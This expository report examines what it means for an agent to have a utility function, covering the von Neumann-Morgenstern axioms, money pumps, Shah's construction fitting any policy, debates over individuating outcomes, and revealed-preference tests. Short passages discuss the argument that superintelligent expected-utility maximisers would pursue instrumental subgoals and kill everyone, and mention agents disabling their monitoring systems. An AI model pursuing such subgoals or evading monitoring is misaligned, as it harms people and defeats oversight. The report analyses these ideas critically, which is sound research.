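# How Much a Utility Function Says About What an Agent Will Do

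## What is claimed when an agent is said to have a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher number. Economists use such functions to explain what consumers buy and why people take out insurance. Philosophers use them to state what rational choice requires, and researchers in artificial intelligence use them to describe the goals of machines. The idea began with gambling in the eighteenth century, when, as Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory*, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer proposed that a gambler should weigh each prize by its worth to him instead of its monetary value, since the same sum tends to matter less to someone who already has a lot. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started instead from an agent's preferences and proved under what conditions such numbers exist.

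Discussions of advanced AI include two claims about utility functions that are hard to reconcile. The first is that any behaviour fits some utility function. The research group AI Impacts writes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that an agent with any history of behaviour could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. This is true even of a creature that only twitches on the ground, since one can write down a function, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah did, that assigns 1 to whatever the creature does and 0 to anything else.

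The other statement is that powerful agents will maximise expected utility, and that this is informative about what they will do. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) treats probabilities and utilities as the one obvious candidate for how a sufficiently advanced machine would look to people who could not catch it choosing inconsistently. AI Impacts summarises the argument's conclusion as "advanced AI will maximize EU [expected utility], roughly". But if any behaviour maximises some utility function, it is hard to see what anyone learns from hearing that a superintelligent machine will maximise one too. Much of the difficulty is in what it means to say that an agent "has" a utility function.

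### From preferences to numbers

An agent's preferences rank one option against another. For example, an agent choosing among an apple, a banana and a cherry might rank the apple above the banana and the banana above the cherry. Writers disagree about what such a ranking is. Thoma gives two usual readings, a disposition to choose and a judgement about which option is more worth choosing, and adds that many economists equate preference with the choice the agent actually made. In this report, a preference is the ranking itself, for which the agent's choices are evidence.

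An outcome is anything to which the utility function assigns a number. In the example the outcomes are fruits, but they could also be states of the whole world at one moment, or entire histories of what the agent observed and did. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an even chance of an apple or a cherry. A sure banana is also a lottery, in which the banana has probability 1. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a policy as a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing the next action from the history so far. A policy therefore specifies how an agent would act in every situation, but it contains no ranking of anything, and much of the trouble with utility functions comes from inferring rankings from policies.

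If the agent ranks the three fruits from best to worst with no gaps or loops, any numbers in the same order can represent the ranking, such as 3 for apple, 2 for banana and 1 for cherry, or 300, 2 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, such an ordinal utility function exists for a finite set of options exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive, and it represents only the order. Averages of ordinal utilities therefore can't be used to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of two prizes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four prizes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second gamble look better.

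To compare gambles, the numbers must also reflect how far apart the outcomes are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, measured this by finding the probability at which an agent is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a sure banana and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of an apple and a 1/4 chance of a cherry. If the cherry has utility 0 and the apple 1, the banana must have utility 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

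That calculation assumes that the agent values a gamble at its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this rule from four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | The agent can rank a sure banana against an even chance of an apple or a cherry, or counts them equal. |
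| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a cycle. | An agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries also prefers apples to cherries. |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as one that lies between them. | A 3/4 chance of an apple, and otherwise a cherry, is as good as a banana. |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. | An agent that prefers apples to bananas also prefers "apple on heads, cherry on tails" to "banana on heads, cherry on tails". |

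The theorem is this. Suppose an agent's preferences over the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes meet all four axioms. Then there is a function *u* from outcomes to numbers such that the agent prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M*, or is indifferent, exactly when

Σ *L*(ω) *u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω) *u*(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes and *L*(ω) is the probability of ω under *L*. The converse holds as well: preferences that fit the formula meet the axioms. The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later proved a stronger result, in 1954, which recovers the agent's probabilities from its preferences along with its utilities.

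The function is unique up to replacing *u* by *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero. The fruit could have utilities 1, 4 and 5 in place of 0, 3/4 and 1 (*a* is 4 and *b* is 1), and every preference between lotteries would stay the same. The preferences therefore don't fix a zero or a unit, so the scale can't be used to conclude that one outcome is twice as good as another, or that one agent values an apple more than a second agent does. Ratios of differences do stay the same. On either scale, the step from cherry to banana is three times the step from banana to apple.

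The theorem does not show that a given agent meets the axioms, and people often do not. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a version of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Most people take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but most people in a separate group prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second group's gambles are the same as the first group's, except that a coin flip beforehand halves every chance of winning. Anyone with both preferences therefore violates the independence axiom, and no utility function over sums of money fits them.

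### Describing, predicting, computing

Someone who says that an agent has a utility function may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the function describes the agent's observed choices, meaning that we can assign numbers to the options so that each choice scores highest among those available. A much stronger claim is that the same numbers, fixed in advance, can be used to predict what the agent will do in situations not yet observed. The third is that the agent stores such a function internally or computes one when it acts.

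A household thermostat, set to 20 degrees and wired to a heater, shows the difference between describing behavior with a utility function and predicting it with one. Description is easy. If utility falls as the room temperature moves away from 20 in either direction, then switching the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm is the best available behavior all winter. Prediction also works, up to a point. Someone who has never seen a window open in that room can work out from the function that an open window on a cold day will keep the heater running longer.

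Levine suggests connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead. When the temperature drops below 20 degrees, the circuit closes and the air conditioner starts. The room gets colder, so the circuit stays closed. A device that maximised closeness to 20 degrees would have switched off. The function that described the winter without an error therefore gives the wrong prediction for the first cold evening after the rewiring. A defender could keep the function by assuming the thermostat believes the heater is still attached, but that belief would have to persist despite any amount of contrary evidence, and the only reason to assume it would be to save the function.

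Another utility function still gives the right prediction in every case after the rewiring. It assigns numbers to the state of the switch instead of the state of the room. The value is 1 if the circuit is closed when the sensor reads below 20 or open when it reads above 20, and 0 otherwise. But this function only copies the wiring diagram, so anyone who had the diagram would not need the numbers.

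An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and touches a contact. A dial sets the target temperature. Nothing in the device assigns a value to each temperature or compares those values, so the claim that it computes utilities is false even in the months when a utility function correctly predicts what it does. Conversely, if someone added a chip that stored a score for every temperature but didn't connect it to the switch, the device would contain a utility function that had no effect on its behavior.

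*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he succeeds, his spending must look as if he had put a single price on a life, setting aside options too large for the remaining budget. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and is offered nothing in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his choices. Both predict that he will refuse an option at $700,000 per life, but they give different predictions for one at $550,000. Robert may have no price in mind. He may consider it taboo even to think of one, and just move money around until he can't see how to save anyone else.

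Arguments about AI can move from one of these claims to another without anyone noticing. Commenting on Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Shah described an argument he had often encountered. It holds that there will be superintelligent agents, and that they will follow principles of rationality and so satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It then infers that one can model them as maximising expected utility, and that they will therefore pursue the subgoals that serve almost any goal, and kill everyone. This last step moves from a description of the agents to a prediction of what they will do. Shah objected that the prediction does not follow from the axioms unless one has already assumed that the agent cares about something.

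Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made a related point in the same discussion. He argued that if maximising expected utility is purely a matter of behaviour, it applies to any agent. If it also depends on internal features, somebody has to say which ones, and he thought nobody had done so satisfactorily. Grace had tied coherence to the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not those an onlooker could use to rationalise its behaviour. That rules out the twitching creature's made-up function, but it does not meet Ngo's demand, because one still has to find the agent's actual preferences, and behaviour is the main evidence for them.

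### Paying to go in a circle

The theorem applies only to agents that meet the axioms, so anyone who expects powerful agents to maximise expected utility needs a reason to expect them to meet the axioms. The usual reason is that an agent that violates them can be made to lose something it values and get nothing in return. The simplest case is an agent that violates transitivity.

An agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and be willing to pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will give a trader the apple and a penny for a cherry, then the cherry and a penny for a banana, and then the banana and a penny for the original apple. It ends up with the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies, and its preferences give it no reason to stop. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

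The agent has followed a dominated strategy, because refusing every trade would have left it with the same apple and three more pennies. No utility function can represent its preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple. The trader does not need to charge for every swap. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a pizza version in which the customer pays a penny for one swap, makes two others for free, and ends up with the original slice.

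The money pump is an argument against cyclic preferences and very little else. All six strict orders of the three fruits avoid the loss, and the argument gives no reason to choose among them. Because it involves no lotteries, it cannot by itself show that an agent with a ranking must also maximize expected utility. That requires separate arguments for continuity, independence and completeness, and completeness has long been disputed. The argument also assumes that the agent cares about pennies and considers each offer without looking ahead to the next.

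Thoma distinguishes using decision theory to judge whether a choice was rational from using it to predict choices. The money pump argument belongs to the first use. A prediction also requires some process that weeds out agents with cyclic preferences. Levine proposes competition, which may over time select for agents that can be modelled well as maximising something, even if nobody designed them to. That is plausible, but it is a conjecture about which agents survive, and its strength depends on how often something in their environment exploits cyclic preferences.

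The argument also depends on the apple at the end being the same outcome as the apple at the start. If the agent cared about the trading itself, or regarded an apple it got in exchange for a banana as different from an apple it had all along, it would finish the round with something new, and so would not have paid for nothing.

Anyone judging a claim about a utility function must first decide what counts as an outcome, such as fruits alone or fruits together with their history, the temperature of the room or the position of the switch. The next question is which choices the claim rules out. If it rules out none, there is nothing further to test. If it rules out some, one can look for other functions that fit the same choices, as two prices fitted Robert's, and then ask whether the numbers explain the choices or only summarise the preferences they came from. Prediction comes last because it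 needs assumptions about what stays the same in a new situation, such as that there is still a heater at the other end of the wire. If the definition of an outcome changes partway through, every later question has to be reconsidered.

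## Decide what counts as an outcome

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem holds whether the outcomes are fruit, world-states (snapshots of the world at one moment) or whole histories, but the choice changes what it means to say that an agent maximises expected utility. The claim rules out a good deal of behaviour when the outcomes are fruit. Rohin Shah showed in 2018, with a one-line construction, that it rules out nothing when they are whole histories.

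### A utility function for any policy

Choose any policy, however strange, and suppose we know it in full, so that for every history *h* we know which action the agent would take next. Then define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects this amount at each step, and its utility is the sum. An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, which is the most any step can yield, so the policy is optimal for *U*. Any policy that departs from it at a history the agent reaches does worse. This argument relies only on what the original policy does.

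Consider a robot that lies on the floor and twitches left or right for three steps, with a random number generator driving its motors. If the generator is the ordinary kind, which computes its numbers from a starting seed, the twitches only look random and the policy is really a table. Suppose the entries it reaches are left, right, right. *U* gives 1 to each twitch that matches the table. A robot that twitched right first and then followed the table would score 2. The robot on the floor scores 3, the highest possible score, so by this measure it is a perfect maximiser.

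Shah's result also holds for a robot whose twitches are truly random, but only because of ties. Suppose a physical process makes each twitch left or right with probability one half, and a run of three twitches goes left, right, right. We can then write down a function that gives 1 to each twitch that happened, but the random policy isn't optimal for that function. Its expected score is only 1.5, while a robot wired to go left, right, right would score 3 for certain. To make the random policy optimal, *U* must give 1 to every twitch the policy might produce. Both twitches then score 1 at every step, so the robot is optimal, but so is every other robot that twitches. The expected utility of a coin flip between two actions is the average of their utilities, which can't exceed the larger one, so a maximiser never gains by randomising.

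The construction fails if the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts. For example, suppose the seeded robot is on a table, and its policy makes it twitch right at step 2, which topples it onto the floor and breaks it. It scores 1 at each of the two steps, for a total of 2. If it had twitched left at step 2, it would have scored 0 for that step but stayed on the table, and it could have scored eight more points by following the policy until the run ended at step 10, for a total of 9. The policy is therefore not optimal for *U*.

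The repair is to withhold all utility from the first deviation onward. The robot gets its point at each step only if its whole history so far, including the latest action, agrees with the policy. If it twitches left at step 2, it finishes the run with 1 point instead of at least 2. In general, an agent that first deviates at step *k* finishes with *k* − 1 points, and it would have had at least *k* by complying. Shah's original version works without the repair if every run has the same length, or if runs never end and the agent discounts later steps enough to keep the sum finite.

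Shah cited an earlier paper from the AI company DeepMind that used the idea for nearly the opposite purpose. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training agents on a reward function learned from a user's feedback. To show that a suitable function exists, the paper defined *H* as the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended, for instance without causing side effects or disabling its monitoring systems. If *H* has any members, it is enough to reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to *H*. Shah's function, once repaired, is the case in which *H* contains only the histories that agree with one given policy.

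*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls this reward function trivial and lists the hard questions its existence leaves open: whether a learned model can represent it, whether a reasonable amount of data would be enough to learn it, and whether the model would generalise correctly. The existence proof also works if *H* is a set of twitches.

### The fruit cycle with a different outcome

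No utility function over fruit fits the agent that paid to trade its apple in a circle. But a utility function can fit if we count the whole sequence of trades as the outcome. For example, each swap could add 1 to the agent's utility, and each penny it pays could subtract 0.1.

| What the agent does | Fruit at the end | Pennies paid | Utility of the trade history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every trade | Apple | 0 | 0 |
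| Makes one trade | Cherry | 1 | 0.9 |
| Makes two trades | Banana | 2 | 1.8 |
| Makes all three trades | Apple | 3 | 2.7 |

Every trade raises the agent's utility by 0.9, so it accepts all of them. It holds an apple in both the top and bottom rows, so a utility function over fruit must have the same value in both. A function over fruit and money must be lower in the bottom row if the agent values money. A function over trade histories can be highest in the bottom row. If outcomes are trade histories, nobody has exploited the agent, because it bought three swaps for three pennies, much as people pay for a carousel ride that ends where it began.

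Richard Ngo illustrates the same ambiguity with a traveller in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. This wastes $150 if the outcomes are cities, but if they are whole journeys, the traveller may prefer this one. Ngo points out that no theorem requires an agent's utility function to be defined over world-states instead of over the whole course of events. Anyone who calls the traveller incoherent is assuming that the outcomes are cities, and needs a reason beyond the axioms for that assumption.

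### What snapshots leave out

World-states are the obvious candidate for people who want the claim to rule something out. Ngo spells out what it would mean to maximise over them. Each state *s* has a fixed value *r*(*s*), and the agent always takes the action with the best expected future:

*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*).

Here *V*(*s*) is the total worth of being in state *s*, and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The past does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the agent's choice only as evidence about the present or the future.

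This is enough to show that an endless round trip can't be optimal, provided that the traveller is free to stay put and money is worth something. Whatever fixed values the three cities have, a traveller who keeps circling gets their average per stop, minus the fares. One who goes to the best city and stays there gets the highest of the three values and stops paying fares. The average can't exceed the highest value, so staying is better. The condition about money is necessary because if every state had the same value whatever the traveller had spent, every policy would be optimal, including circling.

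But snapshots leave out a lot that people care about. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world in any single year doesn't settle whether she has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. He also describes a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be content to play only the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. A limit on the total time or resources a program may use also applies to a whole process, not to any single moment in it.

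Promises have the same structure. Suppose Anna told her dying father, with nobody else in the room, that she would scatter his ashes at sea, and she later did. A snapshot taken afterwards shows ashes in the water, as it would if she had promised nothing and just liked the idea. Her memory would differ in that case, but a false memory of promising would look the same in the snapshot as a true one, and having it wouldn't mean she had kept a promise. Anna cares about a relation between an earlier event and a later one, and a function defined on single moments can't express it.

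One could include the past in each world-state by adding a reliable record of it. Anna's state would then contain entries for the promise and the ashes. This works, but a world-state with a complete and unforgeable record is equivalent to a history, so the traveller's round trip becomes permissible again. A traveller who returns to San Francisco has a record of two other cities that a traveller who stayed home lacks, and a utility function can assign higher utility to the state with that record.

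The problem remains even if we leave out deliberate records. Ngo observes that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller is older and has new memories, and the sun has moved. Strictly speaking, the trip ended in a different state, so these choices cannot reveal a cycle even if we define outcomes as world-states. He also considers an argument from physics. If the laws of nature are reversible, the exact microscopic state of the world contains all the information about its past, so exact world-states have every problem that histories have.

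We therefore have to decide which differences to ignore. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, because the memory of having refused seems too slight to matter. But it would be a mistake to ignore all memories. An agent may go to a place it knows is bad to learn something there, and then come back. If we leave its memory out of the state, it seems to have gone in a circle for no reason. Ngo thinks the claim that capable agents look coherent has content only if we sort outcomes by the features people find important, excluding those that stretch over time. He has since noted that he is no longer confident his two definitions are helpful, though he stands by the broad argument. The point about sorting holds whichever definitions we use, because it relies only on the fact that every choice leaves some trace.

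### Broome and Dreier on dividing outcomes

By the early 1990s, philosophers had reached the same difficulty by considering sensible people who seem to choose in circles. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle, but nobody would think the guest confused. Taking the big apple is rude if it leaves the host a small one, but not if it leaves an orange, so it is natural to count the two as different outcomes.

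The philosopher John Broome examined this move using the example of a man called Maurice, which *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out in detail. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. And he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, which we can remove by dividing "home" into two outcomes. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

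Unfortunately, the same trick removes every cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, with or without good reason, we can count "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes. Ranking the first at the top and the second at the bottom makes the preferences transitive. Filipović illustrates this with Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If we may divide outcomes as we like, Herb is as rational as Maurice, and the transitivity axiom rules out no preferences. The same trick works for the other axioms, and people have defended the Allais choices this way.

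Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, asked what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality, and saw that individuating outcomes finely threatens to make the theory's axioms trivial. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X. The Y she turned down the first time came at a different time and in different company from the Y she chose the second time. If such differences make them different outcomes, her choices alone can never show that her preferences are cyclic. Shah published a very similar conclusion more than twenty years later.

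The result is especially awkward for followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational in itself and that reason forbids only inconsistent combinations. If consistency forbids nothing, neither does their theory of rationality. Broome argued that the only solution is a rule about what it is rational to prefer, which can take two forms. In the first, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In the second, we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires indifference between any two that lack such a difference.

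Either version makes Herb's preferences irrational. He prefers Fiat offered beside Renault to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat offered beside Volkswagen. If he must also be indifferent between the two Fiat outcomes, his preferences violate transitivity again. Maurice's preferences are still allowed, because cowardice really does make an evening at home worse. But it is now irrational for Herb to prefer one Fiat outcome to the other, whatever else he prefers. A follower of Hume can't accept that any particular preference is irrational in this way, so Broome concluded that a Humean must either allow every pattern of choice or stop being a Humean.

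### Who gets to describe the options

Broome's rule restores content only if we can tell which differences justify a preference, and that is sometimes hard. In Filipović's variation on Maurice's story, Maurice will watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is enough to make this a different outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred is not. But if it isn't enough, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that plainly matters to him. To decide, we'd need to know whether the feeling makes the evening worse, and that seems to depend on whether Maurice may treat the two evenings as different, which is what we were trying to find out.

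Dreier wanted to keep Hume's view, and he looked for the missing constraint in preferences that nobody could act on. As Filipović explains, Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering. Transitivity then requires him to rank home without cowardice above mountaineering. No actual choice can test this, because staying home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is on offer. But Maurice can imagine the comparison. If he says he would still prefer mountaineering to home without cowardice, then redescribing the outcomes hasn't made his preferences transitive.

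With this test, the axioms rule out some preferences, though fewer than one might hope. Herb can pass it too if he says that he would prefer Fiat-beside-Renault to Volkswagen, and nothing in his story prevents him from saying so. Mamou raises a different objection by imagining Mauricette, who chooses in the same circle as Maurice but for another reason. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and gets homesick in Rome only when she could have stayed at home. Rome is therefore the outcome to divide in her case. She fails the test designed for Maurice because she prefers the mountains to home whatever the alternative was, yet her preferences make just as much sense as his. Dreier could ask about every imaginable pairing, but then Mauricette would have to evaluate a long list of impossible choices to find out whether she is rational.

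Mamou proposes to let the agent's own description of the options determine what counts as an outcome. He argues that decision theory has always assumed that whoever describes a problem has included everything the agent cares about. Leonard Savage required this when he wrote that states of the world must leave no relevant aspect undescribed. Maurice is irrational if he tells us he cares only about the destination, but not if he tells us he also cares about cowardice. Decision theory takes the description as given and doesn't assess whether it was the right one. Mamou would leave that question to a separate theory of representation.

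His division of labour clarifies a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people chose between responses to a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the certain option was instead described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble, although the certain option's death toll was the same. To call these people inconsistent, we have to assume that they care only about deaths, so that "200 saved" and "400 dead" are the same outcome. That is probably true of them, but it isn't part of the axioms.

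Mamou's proposal makes Herb's preferences too easy to defend. Filipović replies that the alternatives offered with Fiat are very relevant to Herb, so an honest description of his options will mention them, and his preferences come out transitive. Herb's interests determine both which outcomes he treats as different and how he ranks them, so his ranking will hardly ever contradict the way he divides them. Requiring the agent to give the description before it chooses helps a good deal. If Maurice has said that cowardice is the only thing he minds about the alternatives, he can't later explain away a new cycle by mentioning the documentary. This requirement helps less with an agent that can't give a description, such as the robot on the floor, or one whose description we have no reason to believe.

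Another approach is to use Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which handles both coarse and fine descriptions. It assigns values to propositions, and the value of a vague proposition is the average of the values of the more precise ones it covers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose home without cowardice is worth 10 to Maurice and home with cowardice is worth 2. If he thinks the two equally likely, plain "home" is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, so the coarse and fine values are consistent. But as Mamou shows, this doesn't settle whether Maurice was evaluating plain "home" or one of the precise versions when we offered it to him. Once he knows what he is turning down, he will be thinking of a precise version, and we still have to ask whether he was entitled to use that description.

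Filipović would keep outcomes coarse and give up transitivity as a universal rule. On his view, an outcome is something one could offer, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives, so staying at home is the same outcome whether or not Maurice refused the mountains. Outcomes can still include some facts about the past, since owning $100 you stole is different from owning $100 someone gave you. Maurice's preferences then really do form a cycle, and it is reasonable for him to have them.

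His main argument for coarse outcomes is that the money pump works only with them. Suppose Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to exchange Rome for an evening at home. The trader then offers the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays to go, and he is back where he began with less money. He lost it even though his finely divided preferences were transitive all along. Broome thought this no more a sign of irrationality than if the trader had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader used no trick and no information that Maurice lacked. Even if Broome is right about Maurice, his defence implies that losing money in a circle is not enough to show that someone violated an axiom. The money pump can support transitivity for goods that people trade, but not for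 outcomes that include the alternatives the agent turned down.

### What the agent would do in other situations

Shah's function and Herb's excuses fit the choices we happened to see, but perhaps they would fail if we knew what the agent would do in every possible situation. We could plausibly learn this about a computer program, since an engineer can often run it again with different inputs.

A machine has two buttons. The left one gives an apple and the right one gives a banana. An agent presses the left button. It may prefer apples, or it may like pressing buttons on the left. We therefore ask what it would do if it knew that someone had swapped the wires. If it would press the left button again, it would be choosing a banana over an apple after doing the reverse, and no utility function that ranks one fruit above the other fits both choices. The first press alone did not rule out such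 a function, so the objection is correct for outcomes such as fruit.

It did so because the same apple appeared in two different choices. If no outcome appears in more than one choice, the choices can't contradict each other, and describing outcomes in finer detail makes such repetitions rarer. The table assumes that the agent strictly prefers what it chooses.

| What counts as an outcome | What the agent's choices in every situation could rule out |
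|---|---|
| Goods, whatever the alternatives were | Cycles, and different choices from the same pair of goods |
| Goods together with the alternative turned down | Different choices from the same pair, but no cycles between pairs |
| World-states without traces of the past | Paying to circle for ever when the agent could stay put |
| World-states with complete records | Nothing |
| Complete histories, including the agent's actions | Nothing |

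The last row may be surprising, and Shah himself has conceded in discussion that the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is not empty once we know its counterfactual behaviour. That is true when the outcomes are fruit but not when they are complete histories, because Shah's construction already starts from the agent's entire policy, including what it would do after histories that never occur.

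In the repaired version, an agent that has deviated once gets nothing from then on, so all its later actions tie and the function doesn't determine which one it will take. We can fix this by returning to Shah's original *U* and making obedience to the policy worth 1/3 at step 1, 1/9 at step 2, 1/27 at step 3 and so on. Everything an agent could still gain after step *t* adds up to at most half of what step *t* is worth, so it never benefits from disobeying now to gain more later, whether or not the run can end early. Any policy without randomness is then strictly the best one after every history, including histories the policy itself would never produce. Even if we knew everything the robot would do in every circumstance, we could not rule out that it was maximising this function.

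Knowing how the agent ranks complete histories would be different from knowing its actions. If it said it preferred complete history A to B, B to C, and C to A, it would violate transitivity. We couldn't remove the violation by describing the histories in more detail, because a complete history already includes every detail. But only one complete history ever happens, so, as Ngo notes, these preferences are hypothetical. We couldn't test them by offering the agent two histories at a time, because each offer would become an event in the history that followed. We would have to ask the agent, as Dreier would ask Maurice, or examine its internal workings.

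## Check which choices the claim rules out

Once we have fixed the outcomes, we can count the patterns of choice that a utility function excludes. Suppose an agent chooses once from each pair of fruits: apple or banana, banana or cherry, and apple or cherry. This allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. A utility function that assigns a different number to each fruit ranks them in one of 6 orders, and each order produces a different pattern. The other 2 patterns are cycles. In one, the agent chooses apple over banana, banana over cherry and cherry over apple, and in the other it makes the opposite choice from each pair. Claiming that the agent has such a utility function therefore rules out a quarter of the possible patterns.

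The same reasoning works for any number of options. With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and so 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) patterns. There are *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and any two of them disagree about at least one pair, so no two orders give the same pattern. The share of patterns that fit some strict utility function is therefore

*n*! / 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

| Options | Patterns of strict choice | Patterns that fit | Share |
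|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

The share falls quickly because adding an option to *n* existing ones multiplies the number of orders by only *n* + 1, but the number of patterns by 2^*n*. A claim about ten goods is therefore very strong if we observe all 45 choices. But if we only offer the apple against each of the other nine fruits, all 512 patterns fit, because we can rank every fruit that beat the apple above it and the rest below.

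Larger menus add restrictions. If the agent also chooses once from all three fruits, there are 8 × 3 = 24 possible patterns, but still only 6 fit, because the order already determines which of the three it takes.

### When ties are allowed

So far every fruit has had a different number. If two fruits can have the same number, the effect depends on whether the agent can report indifference. If it can, each pair has three possible answers, so three fruits give 27 patterns. Of these, 13 fit a utility function: the 6 strict orders, 3 with a tie for first place, 3 with a tie for last place, and 1 with all three level. That is 48% of the patterns, down from 75% without ties. With four options, 75 of 729 patterns fit, and with five, 541 of 59,049 fit, which is less than 1%.

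But suppose the agent must take one fruit from each pair, and we see only what it takes. A function that assigns 1 to every fruit then fits all 8 patterns, including the cycles, because any choice between equals is a best choice. Forced choices can't test completeness either, because an agent with no view about bananas and cherries must still take one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if preferences merely represent choices, completeness holds automatically whenever the agent has to choose something.

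To test transitivity, we need evidence that some of the choices were not ties. Willingness to pay is one kind of evidence, since an agent that gives up a penny it values to swap a banana for an apple cannot be indifferent between the two.

### What a shopping basket reveals

Prices in purchase records provide the same kind of evidence. A shopper who buys one basket when another was cheaper could have bought the cheaper one and had money left over. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the tests economists have built on this observation.

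The tests need one assumption about the shopper, because a constant utility function fits any purchases. It is enough to assume that, for any basket, she would prefer some slightly different one. Spare money then always lets her buy a basket she likes better, so she must strictly prefer the basket she bought to any cheaper one. She must also like it at least as much as any basket that cost the same.

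Economists write *x* R *y* when the shopper bought basket *x* and *y* would have cost no more at that day's prices, and *x* P *y* when *y* would have cost strictly less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any chain of purchases in which

*x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ and *x*ₖ P *x*₁.

Such a chain would require *x*₁ to be at least as good as *x*ₖ, and *x*ₖ to be strictly better than *x*₁.

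Here is a violation with two goods. In the first week, apples cost $3 a kilo and bananas $2, and Nina buys a kilo of apples. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys a kilo of bananas. Her $3 would have bought 1.5 kilos of bananas in the first week. If she prefers more fruit to less, she must like a kilo of apples at least as much as 1.5 kilos of bananas, and so strictly more than one kilo of bananas. By the same reasoning, her second purchase means she likes a kilo of bananas strictly more than a kilo of apples. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

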